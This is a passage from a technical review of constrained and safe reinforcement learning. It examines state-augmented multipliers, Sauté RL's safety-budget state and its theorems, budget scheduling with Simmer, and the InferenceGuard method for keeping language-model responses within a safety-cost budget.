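| 4 | B | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 6 | A | 0 | 0.6 |
| 7 | B | 0.6 | 0 |

In step 4, for example, the robot is at B. The multiplier for A rises by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. The multiplier for B would fall by 0.7, from 0.3 to $-0.4$, so the rule sets it to 0. After step 7 the multipliers are the same as after step 2, so the pattern A, B, A, A, B repeats forever. The robot spends 60% of its time at A and 40% at B, although it uses only two policies, "stay at A" and "stay at B", and each alone violates a requirement.

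The multipliers serve as a memory of past shortfalls. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that if a multiplier starts at zero and never has to be cut off at zero, it is proportional to the accumulated shortfall. The cut-off limits how much credit the system gets for an earlier surplus.

One therefore cannot stop the updates and keep the current policy, because the robot would stay at one door. Ordinary primal-dual training, which updates the policy and the multipliers together, has the same problem and reacts more slowly, because the policy has to relearn its behaviour each time the multipliers change. In a small monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw a multiplier pass the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts of ten steps, while the policy switched only after about 390,000. With the multiplier in the state, the policy switched in the same rollout in which the multiplier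 passed that point.

*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) deliberately uses the multipliers' oscillation to make agents alternate between tasks. The agents coordinate by passing the multipliers over a communication network.

### What holds with probability one

Let $A_i(T)$ be the average of $r_i$ over the first $T$ steps of a run. The main theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues states that the running system satisfies

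$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\lim_{T\to\infty} A_i(T) \ge c_i\Big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This formula describes the time average along a single run, with no expectation, which is stronger than meeting the requirement on average over runs. Suppose the robot makes one random choice at the start, staying at A forever with probability 0.65 and at B forever otherwise. Its expected shares of time are 65% and 35%, which meet both requirements, but every run violates one of them, an outcome the theorem rules out.

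Much of the proof rests on a simple inequality. Each update raises a multiplier by at least $\eta$ times the latest shortfall, since the cut-off at zero can only make the multiplier larger. Adding up $K$ updates gives

$$c_i - (\text{average of } r_i \text{ so far}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{i,K} - \lambda_{i,0}}{\eta K}.$$

This holds in every run and for any policy. If the multiplier stays bounded, the shortfall in the average shrinks to zero. For the guard robot, neither multiplier ever exceeds 0.8, so after $K$ steps neither share of time is more than $0.8/K$ below its requirement.

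What remains is to show that the multipliers do not grow without limit, and for this the theorem needs several assumptions:

- For every multiplier vector that comes up, the system runs a policy that exactly maximises the weighted long-run reward. If there are ties, any maximiser will do.
- Some policy exceeds all the requirements by a positive margin.
- The differences $r_i - c_i$ are bounded.
- The average over $T_0$ steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

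The first two assumptions together limit how large the multipliers can become. When the multipliers are large, the requirements dominate the weighted reward. Since some policy exceeds every requirement, an exact maximiser must then produce a net surplus, which pushes the multipliers back down. The smaller the margin by which that policy exceeds the requirements, the larger the multipliers may become.

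The guard robot meets all four assumptions, but the last one would fail if it needed several steps to walk between the doors, because the average after a switch would include the walk. To cover such cases, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a second version of the result for estimates with a small bias. This version requires long enough periods between updates and a further condition on how the optimisation problem behaves for large multipliers. It keeps the probability-one statement but gives a slightly weaker guarantee on the main reward.

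In the original version, the expected long-run reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ bounds the differences $r_i - c_i$. A smaller step size therefore brings the reward closer to the optimum but weakens the bound on the shortfall, which has $\eta$ in the denominator.

The theorem guarantees nothing about any finite run. The guard robot spends 61 of its first 102 steps at A, or 59.8%. Its share at A also falls slightly below 60% in every later cycle, even though the limit is exactly 60%.

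With safety costs, the gap between the limit and a finite run can be much more serious. Suppose the long-run average cost must be at most 0.1 per step. A run with a cost of 1 in each of the first million steps and an average of 0.1 afterwards satisfies this constraint. Its total cost eventually exceeds every finite budget, as does that of any run whose average settles at 0.1. The long-run guarantee therefore does not imply the almost-sure cumulative constraint $\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1$. The converse holds for an undiscounted cost, since a run with a finite total cost has a long-run average of zero.

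The theorem also does not cover a ban on all damage, which sets the limit at zero. The theorem requires a policy whose average cost is below the limit by a positive margin, and the average of a nonnegative cost cannot be below zero.

### Does training produce such a policy?

In an appendix on earlier work, Sootla and colleagues object that it is unclear whether the algorithm trains a policy that satisfies the constraint almost surely. They also consider the multiplier unnecessary, since a policy can track the remaining safety budget directly.

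Their restatement of the theorem puts an expectation inside the limit and omits the division by $T$. The expectation makes the left-hand side a non-random number, so "almost surely" would add nothing. Without the division, the formula concerns a total instead of an average. The original theorem has neither problem and establishes a probability-one property of individual runs.

The objection is still right about training, because the theorem assumes exact maximisers and does not show that any learning algorithm finds them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state this condition: they write that the trained policy maximises the Lagrangian if the network is "sufficiently expressive", and they discuss execution "assuming that training succeeds". In terms of the four questions above, the guarantee holds at the optimum and does not extend to the learned policy.

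The inequality for the shortfall holds for any policy, so an imperfect policy still meets the constraint if the multipliers grow more slowly than the number of updates. Suppose the guard robot learns to go to B only when $\lambda_B$ exceeds $\lambda_A$ by more than 2, a higher threshold than is optimal. It still settles at 70% of its time at A and 30% at B, which meets both requirements. If instead the network always chooses A regardless of the multipliers, the robot never visits B and $\lambda_B$ grows by 0.3 per step forever. A designer would therefore have to show that the learned policy eventually responds to a large multiplier, including values outside the range sampled in training. This condition is weaker than exact optimality, but the theorem does not establish it for a trained network.

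The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited to an easy case. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a simulated agent to divide its time among four regions of a square, with minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. They present this as what the theorem guarantees, although the theorem does not cover finite runs or policies with training errors. The requirements also add up to only half of the agent's time, which leaves plenty of room for such errors.

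### A finite-time result without a multiplier

A September 2026 paper, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, gives a guarantee for learning from finite data. Its method replaces the multiplier with a variable $z$ that records the cumulative violation. If $g$ is a constraint reward whose long-run average must be at least zero, each step changes $z$ to $z - g$, up to rounding. Unlike the multiplier, $z$ can become negative, so an earlier surplus can offset later violations.

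The method changes the reward to

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the next value of $z$. The function $\Phi$ is zero for negative $z$, then rises quadratically up to a width $W$, and after that in a straight line. Its slope acts as the price of a further violation. For example, take a run of $T = 10{,}000$ steps and a problem where some policy beats the requirement by a margin of $\gamma = 0.1$. The paper's settings give $W = \sqrt{T} = 100$ and a maximum price of $2/\gamma = 20$. The price is then about 10 at a cumulative violation of 50, and it stays at 20 from 100 onwards.

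This penalty rises with the accumulated shortfall, much as a multiplier does. But the planner uses a single fixed reward function on the larger state $(s,z)$, whereas a separately updated multiplier changes the reward from one round of planning to the next, which makes the learning error harder to bound. Over a whole run, the penalty terms cancel except for the last one, so the total modified reward equals the original total minus $\Phi$ of the final $z$. A high total therefore limits both the loss of reward and the final violation.

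By the theorem, with probability at least $1-3\delta$, the loss of reward relative to the best stationary feasible policy and the cumulative violation both grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. The average violation per step therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The best earlier bounds for an efficient algorithm in the same setting grew as $T^{2/3}$.

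This guarantee applies to the actions the system takes while it learns. The algorithm re-estimates the transition probabilities and computes a new policy about $\sqrt{T}$ times during the run. The theorem covers the whole sequence of policies, but it does not guarantee that the last one will satisfy the constraints if it is used later. The result is also not almost-sure, because the designer fixes $T$ and $\delta$ in advance and the algorithm sets its parameters from them, so the theorem does not describe one endless run. The cumulative violation is a signed sum, so steps that satisfy a constraint with room to spare can offset steps that violate it.

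The assumptions are also demanding. The states and actions must be finite in number, and the reward and constraint functions must be known. The algorithm also needs as inputs the margin $\gamma$ and two numbers that measure how strongly the best policy's long-run results depend on its starting state. The bound on the violation contains the factor $|S|^2|A|\sqrt{T}$, whose constants can be large. With 100 states and 4 actions, $|S|^2|A|$ is 40,000. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would be worse than the trivial one, a violation of 1 at every step, until $T$ exceeded 1.6 billion.

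The method can do far better in practice than this worst-case bound. In ten simulated runs of 32,000 steps on a small test problem, its average loss of reward and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps and were lower than those of a recent algorithm that uses a multiplier.

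## Sauté RL and the remaining safety budget

A limit on the long-run average allows the total harm in a run to grow forever. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues proposed in 2022, limits the total instead. It adds the remaining safety budget to the state (the name stands for "safety augmented") and penalizes every step after a run has gone over budget. The damage counter of Castellano and colleagues is similar but tracks whole units of damage in a finite problem, while Sauté RL handles damage of any size and works with neural networks.

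### The safety state

Sootla and colleagues describe the task by a cost to minimise instead of a reward. In their notation, $c(s,a)$ is the task cost and $l(s,a) \ge 0$ is the safety cost. With a discount factor $\gamma_l$ for safety, the limit on a run is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_l^t\, l(s_t,a_t) \le d.$$

Since $l$ is never negative, the final total is within the budget exactly when the running total is within it at every step, so the system can check the limit as it goes.

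Before step $t$, the unspent budget is $d$ minus the discounted costs so far. A cost at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma_l^t$ of its size, so the system can afford a correspondingly larger one. The safety state $z_t$ expresses the unspent budget in the units of step $t$:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\gamma_l^t}\Big(d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma_l^k\, l(s_k,a_k)\Big).$$

Writing out the same formula for $t+1$ gives the update rule:

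$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

For example, with a budget of 10, $\gamma_l = 0.5$ and a first cost of 4, the remaining budget is 6. Costs at the next step count half, so the next cost can be at most 12 without exceeding the budget. The rule gives the same number, $(10-4)/0.5 = 12$. A cost of 13 would make $z$ negative for the rest of the run.

The update does not depend on $t$, so the pair $(s,z)$ is the state of an ordinary MDP and the policy does not need $t$ as an input. Sootla and colleagues trace the technique to Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), who used it in control theory for systems with known dynamics. Later, *Beyond Hard Constraints* applied the same update to learning from fixed datasets, and *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applied it to text generation.

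Dividing by $\gamma_l$ widens the range of budgets over which the network has to learn to act. With $\gamma_l = 0.99$, an unused budget grows 7.5-fold over 200 steps. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_l = 1$ in all their experiments with Sauté RL, which reduces the update to subtraction. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) tried both versions in a related method, and the discounted one performed substantially worse.

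### Three theorems about exact solutions

Sauté RL removes the constraint by changing the task cost. In the ideal version, the new cost is

$$\tilde c_\infty(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} c(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0, \\ +\infty & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

The practical version, $\tilde c_n$, replaces the infinite value with a finite penalty $n$. Both versions are costs per step, so standard algorithms can try to minimise the discounted sum of either.

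By Theorem 1, three problems have the same optimal policies when the system is deterministic: the original constrained problem, the problem with the infinite cost, and a Lagrangian problem that evaluates each policy at its worst multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. The worst multiplier is zero for a policy within budget and infinite for one that exceeds it, so the Lagrangian problem also gives infinite cost to any policy that exceeds the budget. The equivalence requires a feasible policy. Without one, every policy has infinite cost in the two unconstrained problems, so all policies are equally optimal there.

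**Theorem 2** allows random transitions and a finite $n$. It makes three assumptions:

- The cost $\tilde c_n$ is bounded, measurable, nonnegative and lower semi-continuous, which means that at a jump it takes the lower of the two values.
- The set of actions is compact, for example a closed and bounded range of motor torques.
- The transitions of the pair $(s,z)$ are weakly continuous, so a small change in the state or action changes the distribution of the next state only slightly.

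Under these assumptions the best achievable cost $V_n^*$ satisfies a Bellman equation,

$$V_n^*(s,z) = \min_a \Big[\, \tilde c_n(s,z,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V_n^*(s',z') \Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for the task. An optimal policy needs only $s$ and $z$ as inputs. As $n$ increases, $V_n^*$ rises towards $V_\infty^*$, the best achievable cost with the infinite charge.

Sootla and colleagues call the assumptions "rather mild", but not all of their experiments meet them. Lower semi-continuity at $z = 0$ requires $n$ to be at least as large as the task cost there. Weak continuity requires the safety cost to have no jumps, because $z'$ depends directly on that cost. The safety cost rises smoothly from zero in their pendulum tasks, but in their Safety Gym tasks it jumps as soon as the robot enters the hazard.

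Theorem 3 gives the almost-sure guarantee. If a policy is optimal for the infinite-cost problem and has a finite expected cost, then it also minimises the expected task cost subject to $z_t \ge 0$ at every step, almost surely.

The proof starts from the fact that any positive probability of a violation would make the expected cost infinite, as with the infinite damage term that Castellano and colleagues use for a budget of zero. So if a policy's expected cost is finite, $z$ stays nonnegative with probability one. Any other policy that satisfies the constraint also avoids the infinite cost, so its expected cost is the same in both problems. If it had a lower task cost than the policy that is optimal for the infinite-cost problem, it would also have a lower expected cost in that problem, which is a contradiction.

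### From the theorem to a trained policy

Theorem 3 assumes that a policy with finite cost exists. Sootla and colleagues give a system with Gaussian transitions as an example of weak continuity, but such a system may have no feasible policy, as with Gaussian pushes on a robot. If no feasible policy exists, Theorem 2 still holds for each finite $n$, but Theorem 3 does not apply. Training with a finite $n$ will still return a policy, with no sign that the almost-sure problem has no solution. In Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues fixed the position of the hazard, which the benchmark normally places at random, to avoid "unsolvable problems".

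Even where a safe policy exists, a finite penalty can make an unsafe one optimal. The following illustration is not from the paper. A system has one decision left to make. The safe action has a task cost of 1 and never exceeds the budget. The risky action costs nothing but exceeds the budget with probability $q$. All later task costs are zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and $n = 200$, the value that Sootla and colleagues used for the double pendulum. After a violation, the discounted charges add up to

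$$200\,(0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots) = \frac{200 \times 0.99}{0.01} = 19{,}800.$$

The expected cost of the risky action is $19{,}800\,q$, compared with 1 for the safe action. The optimal policy therefore takes the risky action whenever $q$ is below $1/19{,}800$, or about 0.00005. Raising $n$ to 100,000 lowers the threshold to about one in ten million, but no finite $n$ lowers it to zero. If the run ends ten steps after the violation, the total cost of a violation for $n = 200$ falls to about 1,900, and the threshold rises to about 0.0005.

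A large penalty still gives a chance constraint. Let $J$ be the expected penalised cost of any policy. A run that goes over budget by step $T$ pays at least $\gamma^T n/(1-\gamma)$ in charges, and all other costs are nonnegative, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{over budget by step } T) \le \frac{(1-\gamma)\,J}{\gamma^T n}.$$

If task costs lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a feasible policy has a total discounted cost of at most 100. The exact optimum for $n = 200$ has no higher cost, so it exceeds the budget within 200 steps with probability at most 3.7%. With $n = 2{,}000$, the bound is 0.37%.

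A finite penalty can be exact if the designer knows how rare violations can be. In the illustration, $n = 200$ gives the right answer if $q$ is zero or at least 0.001. Finite problems require the same kind of knowledge, in the form of a lower bound $\mu$ on transition probabilities. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions another penalty method, P3O, with a proof that a sufficiently large finite coefficient is exact. However, P3O constrains the expected cost, so it does not have to rule out rare violations.

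Training does not find the exact optimum of the finite-penalty problem either. Theorem 2 proves the Bellman equation, but a neural network satisfies it only approximately, and the fit is hardest at the edge of the budget. With $n = 200$ and an endless run, the value is at most 100 just inside the budget if a safe policy exists, and 20,000 just outside it. A network that smooths this jump will misjudge the risk of actions near the edge. A larger $n$ brings the finite-penalty problem closer to the almost-sure one but makes the jump harder to learn.

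The learned policy is usually random as well. The algorithms that Sootla and colleagues use commonly draw continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, which gives every range of actions a positive probability, but an almost-sure constraint requires unsafe actions to have zero probability. If unsafe actions begin four standard deviations to one side of the mean, the policy picks one with probability 0.003% per step, and at least once in 0.6% of 200-step runs. Using the mean action after training removes this randomness, but training optimised the random policy, and none of the three theorems covers the substitution.

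### Tests on simulated robots

Sootla and colleagues implement Sauté RL as a wrapper around the simulator, leaving the learning algorithm unchanged. The wrapper updates $z$, passes it to the policy with the rest of the state, and replaces the reward with the penalty when $z$ is negative. They combined the wrapper with three algorithms that learn directly from experience (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and two that also learn a model of the system (MBPO and PETS). For most comparisons, they trained each method with five random seeds and tested every resulting policy in 100 runs, or 25 for PETS.

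In the pendulum task, a motor swings a pole upright, and the safety cost is highest when the pole leans 25 degrees to one side. With a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the limit in every test run. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) and the Lagrangian versions of the same three algorithms each exceeded the budget in some runs. The two model-based methods also stayed within budget with the wrapper, but lost some task performance.

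In the double pendulum, actions that help the task also tend to raise the safety cost, which makes the weakness of an average limit easier to see. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost met the limit of 40, but individual runs varied widely, and some resembled runs of unconstrained TRPO. Sauté TRPO had the best overall results.

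Sootla and colleagues also removed the parts of their method one at a time. Without the penalty, the policy behaved like unconstrained TRPO. Without $z$ in the state, the double-pendulum policy left part of its budget unused and did worse at the task. In the single pendulum, removing $z$ made little difference. All test runs began from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at a given moment was similar in every run, and the policy lost little information.

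In the reacher task, a robot arm has to avoid a region in space. In the Safety Gym tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a goal behind a large hazard. The following table gives results that Sootla and colleagues computed from training data. Both Sauté RL and the Lagrangian method used TRPO as the underlying algorithm.

| Task and budget | Method | Mean safety cost | 99th percentile | Task score (higher is better) |
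|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 10 | Sauté | 4.51 | 9.12 | −61.35 |
| Reacher, 10 | Lagrangian | 6.44 | 14.85 | −61.15 |
| Reacher, 10 | CPO | 9.95 | 13.18 | −60.88 |
| Safety Gym, 20 | Sauté | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.77 |
| Safety Gym, 20 | Lagrangian | 19.21 | 55.05 | 2.96 |
| Safety Gym, 20 | CPO | 17.92 | 58.04 | 2.93 |

Sauté RL reduced the task score by less than 1% in the reacher task and by about 6% in Safety Gym. It used little of its safety budget there, as at least 99% of runs had no safety cost. The mean cost of 0.19 therefore came from at most 1% of runs, which must have averaged about 19 or more, close to the entire budget. In separate Safety Gym tests after training, the trained policies exceeded the limit in a few runs.

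The Safety Gym comparison is also somewhat unfair to the other methods. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so a method that limits only the average had almost nothing to correct. They also tuned the training settings for Sauté TRPO in this environment but left the baselines at their defaults. They did tune the Lagrangian method in the double pendulum and reacher tasks.

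Sootla and colleagues also varied $n$ in the double pendulum. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers in safety cost, as the theory suggests. At 10,000 and 100,000, new outliers appeared in both the safety cost and the task cost, which they attribute to numerical problems, since the task cost per step is at most about 1. The differences were small, and at least 95% of runs stayed below the budget of 40 for every $n$, including $n = 0$. Setting $n = 0$ probably works this well because the software uses rewards, so a policy that goes over budget earns nothing for the rest of the run, which is already a penalty.

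Because the budget is the starting value of $z$, Sootla and colleagues could change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, except that some runs exceeded the limit. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within the limits more reliably.

### What a hundred clean runs can rule out

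Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe "with probability one" because no test run exceeded the budget. The tests support a much weaker claim. If a policy exceeds its budget with probability $q$ in each independent run, the probability of 100 clean runs is $(1-q)^{100}$. This is at least 5% for every $q$ up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

After 100 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For $N$ such runs, the upper bound is approximately $3/N$.

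Pooling the five seeds gives 500 runs and a limit of 0.6%, but that limit applies to the average rate over the five policies. One of them could still have a rate of 3% if the other four had rates of zero. The five seeds provide even less evidence about the training procedure. If the tests could identify a bad policy with certainty, five good ones would still show only that training produces a bad policy less than 45% of the time, again at 95% confidence.

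The policy in the finite-penalty illustration has a violation probability of 0.00005, so it would have a 99.5% chance of passing such a test with 100 clean runs. A tester would need about 60,000 clean runs to rule out a rate that high. No number of clean runs can establish a rate of zero without further assumptions, as in the finite case. The result also applies only to the test conditions. The pendulum always started near its lowest point, so the runs provide no information about other starting positions.

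### Scheduling the budget during training

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, which Sootla and colleagues list among its limitations. In a follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) try to reduce these violations with Simmer, a method that starts with a small safety budget and increases it gradually. They had noticed that smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of safety cost, and suggest that a policy quickly learns to avoid the most dangerous actions. They propose two ways to adjust the budget after each round of training.

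PI Simmer uses a proportional-integral controller, a standard tool in engineering that also regulates things like room temperature. The designer provides a schedule of reference budgets. After each round, the controller computes the error $e$, which is the reference budget minus the highest total safety cost observed in any run. It then changes the training budget by

$$K_p\, e + K_i \sum (\text{recent errors}),$$

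up to a maximum step size. For the pendulum, Sootla and colleagues set $K_p = 0.01$ and $K_i = 0.005$. Suppose the reference budget is 20 and the worst run costs 30, so the error is $-10$. The first correction lowers the budget by $0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15$. If the error stays at $-10$ for ten rounds, the sum reaches $-100$ and the correction grows to 0.6 per round. The full version also smooths the errors and keeps the sum from building up while the step size is at its maximum.

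Q Simmer learns when to change the budget, so the designer does not have to decide this in advance. It treats a short list of budgets as the states of a small MDP, and its actions are to keep the current budget or move to the next lower or higher one. When the worst run is well over budget, lowering gets a reward of 2 and the other actions get $-1$. When the worst run is well under budget, raising gets 2, keeping gets 1 and lowering gets $-1$. In between, keeping and raising both get 1. A standard Q-learning rule updates the value of each action during training.

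On the pendulum, both versions reduced the number of training runs over the limit compared with Sauté PPO, though neither avoided an initial burst of violations. PI Simmer did better, helped by a schedule from the designer. Sootla and colleagues consider this burst unavoidable for a method that starts without knowledge of the system.

They also tested a fixed schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, using six Safety Gym tasks with a limit on the average cost. Compared with the same Lagrangian algorithm at a constant budget of 25, scheduling lowered the safety cost per step over all of training by 22% to 30%. Most of this reduction probably comes directly from the smaller budgets. If training spent equal time at each budget, a policy that always used its full budget would have an average cost of 17.5 per run, or 1.75 per 100 steps in runs of 1,000 steps. The measured rates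 were between 1.77 and 1.83 in five of the six tasks. At the end of training, the average cost was slightly above 25 in three tasks with scheduling and in one without it, but these differences are well within the noise.

The follow-up paper, on Simmer, contains no theorem about safety and lists a "lack of provable safety guarantees" among its limitations. Wachi and colleagues nevertheless give Sauté RL and Simmer the same entries in their survey table: a (near-)optimal policy, and safety guaranteed after convergence but not during training. For Sauté RL, the safety entry is correct only if "convergence" means reaching an exact optimum of the infinite-cost problem, which the algorithm never solves. For Simmer, the entry is stronger than the paper's own claims. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* more carefully describes Sauté RL as reshaping the objective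 "to target" almost-sure constraint satisfaction.

### Charging for the size of a violation

Under Sauté RL, a run that exceeds its budget by 1 at some step receives the same penalties from then on as a run that exceeds it by 1,000 at that step. Moghimi and Ávila Pires criticise this flat penalty because it gives the learning algorithm little information about which violations are worse. After a violation, every action incurs the same penalty $n$, so an optimal policy need not limit further harm.

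*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) makes the penalty depend on the accumulated cost and shows that suitable penalties can represent limits on the expected cost, the probability of a violation or the conditional value at risk. According to Moghimi and Ávila Pires, the method penalizes the entire accumulated cost when the violation occurs, then each further cost as it occurs. The penalty therefore grows with the total cost, but the reward still drops sharply when the accumulated cost exceeds the budget.

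Moghimi and Ávila Pires also object that dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind the Bellman equation, cannot in general optimise an all-or-nothing measure of the total cost over an endless discounted run. This objection applies to the almost-sure problem itself and does not contradict Theorem 2, which concerns an ordinary sum of bounded costs per step. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the Bellman equation may fail when the cost is unbounded.

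Their alternative keeps the remaining budget in the state but constrains the average excess over a budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - b,\, 0)\big] \le 0.$$

Since the excess is never negative, requiring its average to be zero is equivalent to the almost-sure constraint. In training, however, the algorithm tolerates a small positive average, so a large violation counts for more than a small one. The algorithm also estimates rewards and safety costs separately, so changing the constraint's weight does not invalidate either estimate.

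They tested several versions in a Safety Gym task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. The table gives the results for a budget of 25, from five training runs with 1,000 test runs each.

| Constraint | Budget in the state? | Return | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | 36.7 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost | Yes | 36.8 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average excess, trained for many budgets | Yes | 33.3 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
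| Average excess, trained for one budget | Yes | 30.1 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Adding the budget to the state did not reduce the number of violations when the constraint applied only to the average cost. Constraining the excess over the budget reduced violations but also lowered the return. Even the most cautious version exceeded the budget in 0.7% of runs, and a policy with that violation rate would show no violations in about half of all 100-run tests.

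Across 16 navigation tasks of this kind, the version trained for many budgets outperformed all the baselines, including Sauté RL, by a large margin. The ranking compares the returns of methods whose average cost is below 25, so preventing violations in individual runs does not improve Sauté RL's rank. Moghimi and Ávila Pires say a key limitation of their method is the lack of theoretical analysis.

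## InferenceGuard and safe text generation

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing is also a sequence of decisions. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, by Xiaotong Ji and colleagues, applies the ideas behind Sauté RL to these decisions. Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches for a response that stays within a safety budget. Text is easier to control than a robot in one respect, because the next state is certain once the system picks a token. But harm can't be measured directly, so the guarantee depends on a neural network that estimates it.

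### Text as a constrained MDP

The state is the prompt $x$ and the text written so far, $y_{<t}$. The action is the next token $y_t$, and the transition adds that token to the text. A reward model rates how helpful the complete response is, and the task cost is the negative of this rating. A cost model trained on human judgements of harmful and harmless text supplies the safety cost.

The rest is as in Sauté RL. The total safety cost must almost surely stay within the budget $d$, the safety state $z$ tracks the remaining budget, and the penalty $n$ replaces the task cost once no budget is left.

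Ji and colleagues then move the problem into the model's latent space, the internal activations it computes as it processes the text. A policy in this space chooses the next token from the activations and $z$. The practical reason is to save computation. The activations already summarise the text, so a critic that takes them as input can be much smaller than the language model. Their critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the models it guides.

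### What the theorems prove

Theorem 1 extends the finite-penalty result of Sootla and colleagues, including its Bellman equation, to the latent space. The assumptions on costs and transitions are nearly the same, including a bounded and nonnegative task cost. The theorem's additional claim that an optimal policy in the latent space is also optimal for the text itself has no counterpart in Sauté RL.

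This claim requires that the costs be exactly the same whether one computes them from the text or from the activations, and that a new token change both in corresponding ways. If two texts had identical activations but different safety costs, a policy that reads only the activations could not treat them differently, and the proof would fail. The assumption is plausible for the full set of activations, since these models keep some for every earlier token, but less plausible for the critic, which compresses them before making its predictions.

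The experiments violate the assumption that the task cost is nonnegative, because they define it as the negative of a helpfulness score that averages between 6 and 10 for most methods. Adding a large enough constant to the final cost of every response would fix this without changing which response is best.

Theorem 2 applies the almost-sure guarantee of Sauté RL to text, with the same proof. The infinite-penalty problem must have an optimal policy with finite expected cost, which here means the prompt must have at least one response within budget.

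Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with probability approaching one", but their proof establishes the stronger property that the constraint holds with probability equal to one. A probability approaching one describes a sequence of policies, for example with violation rates of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, and every policy in such a sequence can violate the constraint.

In text generation, the vocabulary is finite and responses have a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible responses. A policy therefore satisfies the constraint almost surely exactly when every response it can produce is within budget. An ordinary language model does not meet this condition, because it gives every token a positive probability and can therefore produce any text up to the maximum length, including texts that exceed the budget. Some systems cut off the least likely tokens, but Ji and colleagues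 sampled without the usual cut-offs.

The finite penalty causes less trouble here than in Sauté RL, where, for any finite $n$, a policy could be optimal despite violating the constraint if violations were rare enough. In text generation, the system determines the whole response by choosing its tokens, so the outcome is not uncertain. If the prompt has a response within budget and the penalty is larger than the highest possible task cost, every response over budget is worse than every response within it, and the exact optimum is safe. Finding that optimum is still a practical problem, and the cost model may not measure harm correctly.

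### Searching for a response

InferenceGuard builds a response by searching in blocks of 32 tokens, without computing the optimal policy. In the main tests, the search sampled 128 candidate continuations from the language model, scored them, and kept the best quarter as starting points for the next block. Responses were limited to 128 tokens, so each took at most four blocks.

Let $\hat p$ be the critic's estimate of the probability that the finished response will be within budget, and $\hat c$ its estimate of the final task cost. The score of a candidate, where lower is better, is

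$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \text{actual task cost} & \text{if the response is complete and } z > 0, \\ \hat c & \text{if it is incomplete and } \hat p > 0.5, \\ n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the cost model can score partial text, the search can also check $z$ directly after each block. Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard with and without the critic.

The critic was trained on five responses that the language model generated for each training prompt, labelled with their final task cost and whether $z$ was still positive. It therefore learns how a response will probably end if the unguided model completes it. The Bellman equation in Theorem 1 instead defines how well the response could end if every later choice were optimal. If the model would complete a block safely 10% of the time, the critic should give it $\hat p = 0.1$, and the search then assigns the penalty, even though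 a search over the following blocks could probably find one of the safe endings. The opposite error is also possible, because a candidate with $\hat p = 0.6$ may have no safe ending that the search can reach.

If none of the candidates is safe, the search samples again with a diversity term. It counts the tokens that appeared at each position in the failed candidates and lowers their language-model scores enough that they cannot appear there again. The new candidates have to begin differently, so one of them is more likely to be safe. But the rule ignores context, so it can exclude a safe sentence that shares a word with a failed one at the same position.

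The main tests allowed two rounds of sampling per block. After the last round, the search continues with the candidates it has, even if all are unsafe, and eventually returns the best complete response. InferenceGuard can therefore return a response that exceeds the budget, which the optimal policy in Theorem 2 never does.

A stricter final step would prevent this. The cost model can score the complete response before the user sees it, so the system could replace any response over budget with a standard refusal. If the refusal itself scored within budget, the system's output would satisfy the constraint with probability one, without a critic or a Bellman equation. The search would still be useful for finding more helpful responses.

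### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-evaluation prompts, with a budget of 10. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters: Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The table also includes two simpler search methods, best-of-N and beam search, with the safety state added. Best-of-N samples many responses and picks the best, while beam search searches block by block.

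| Model | Method | Average helpfulness | Within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
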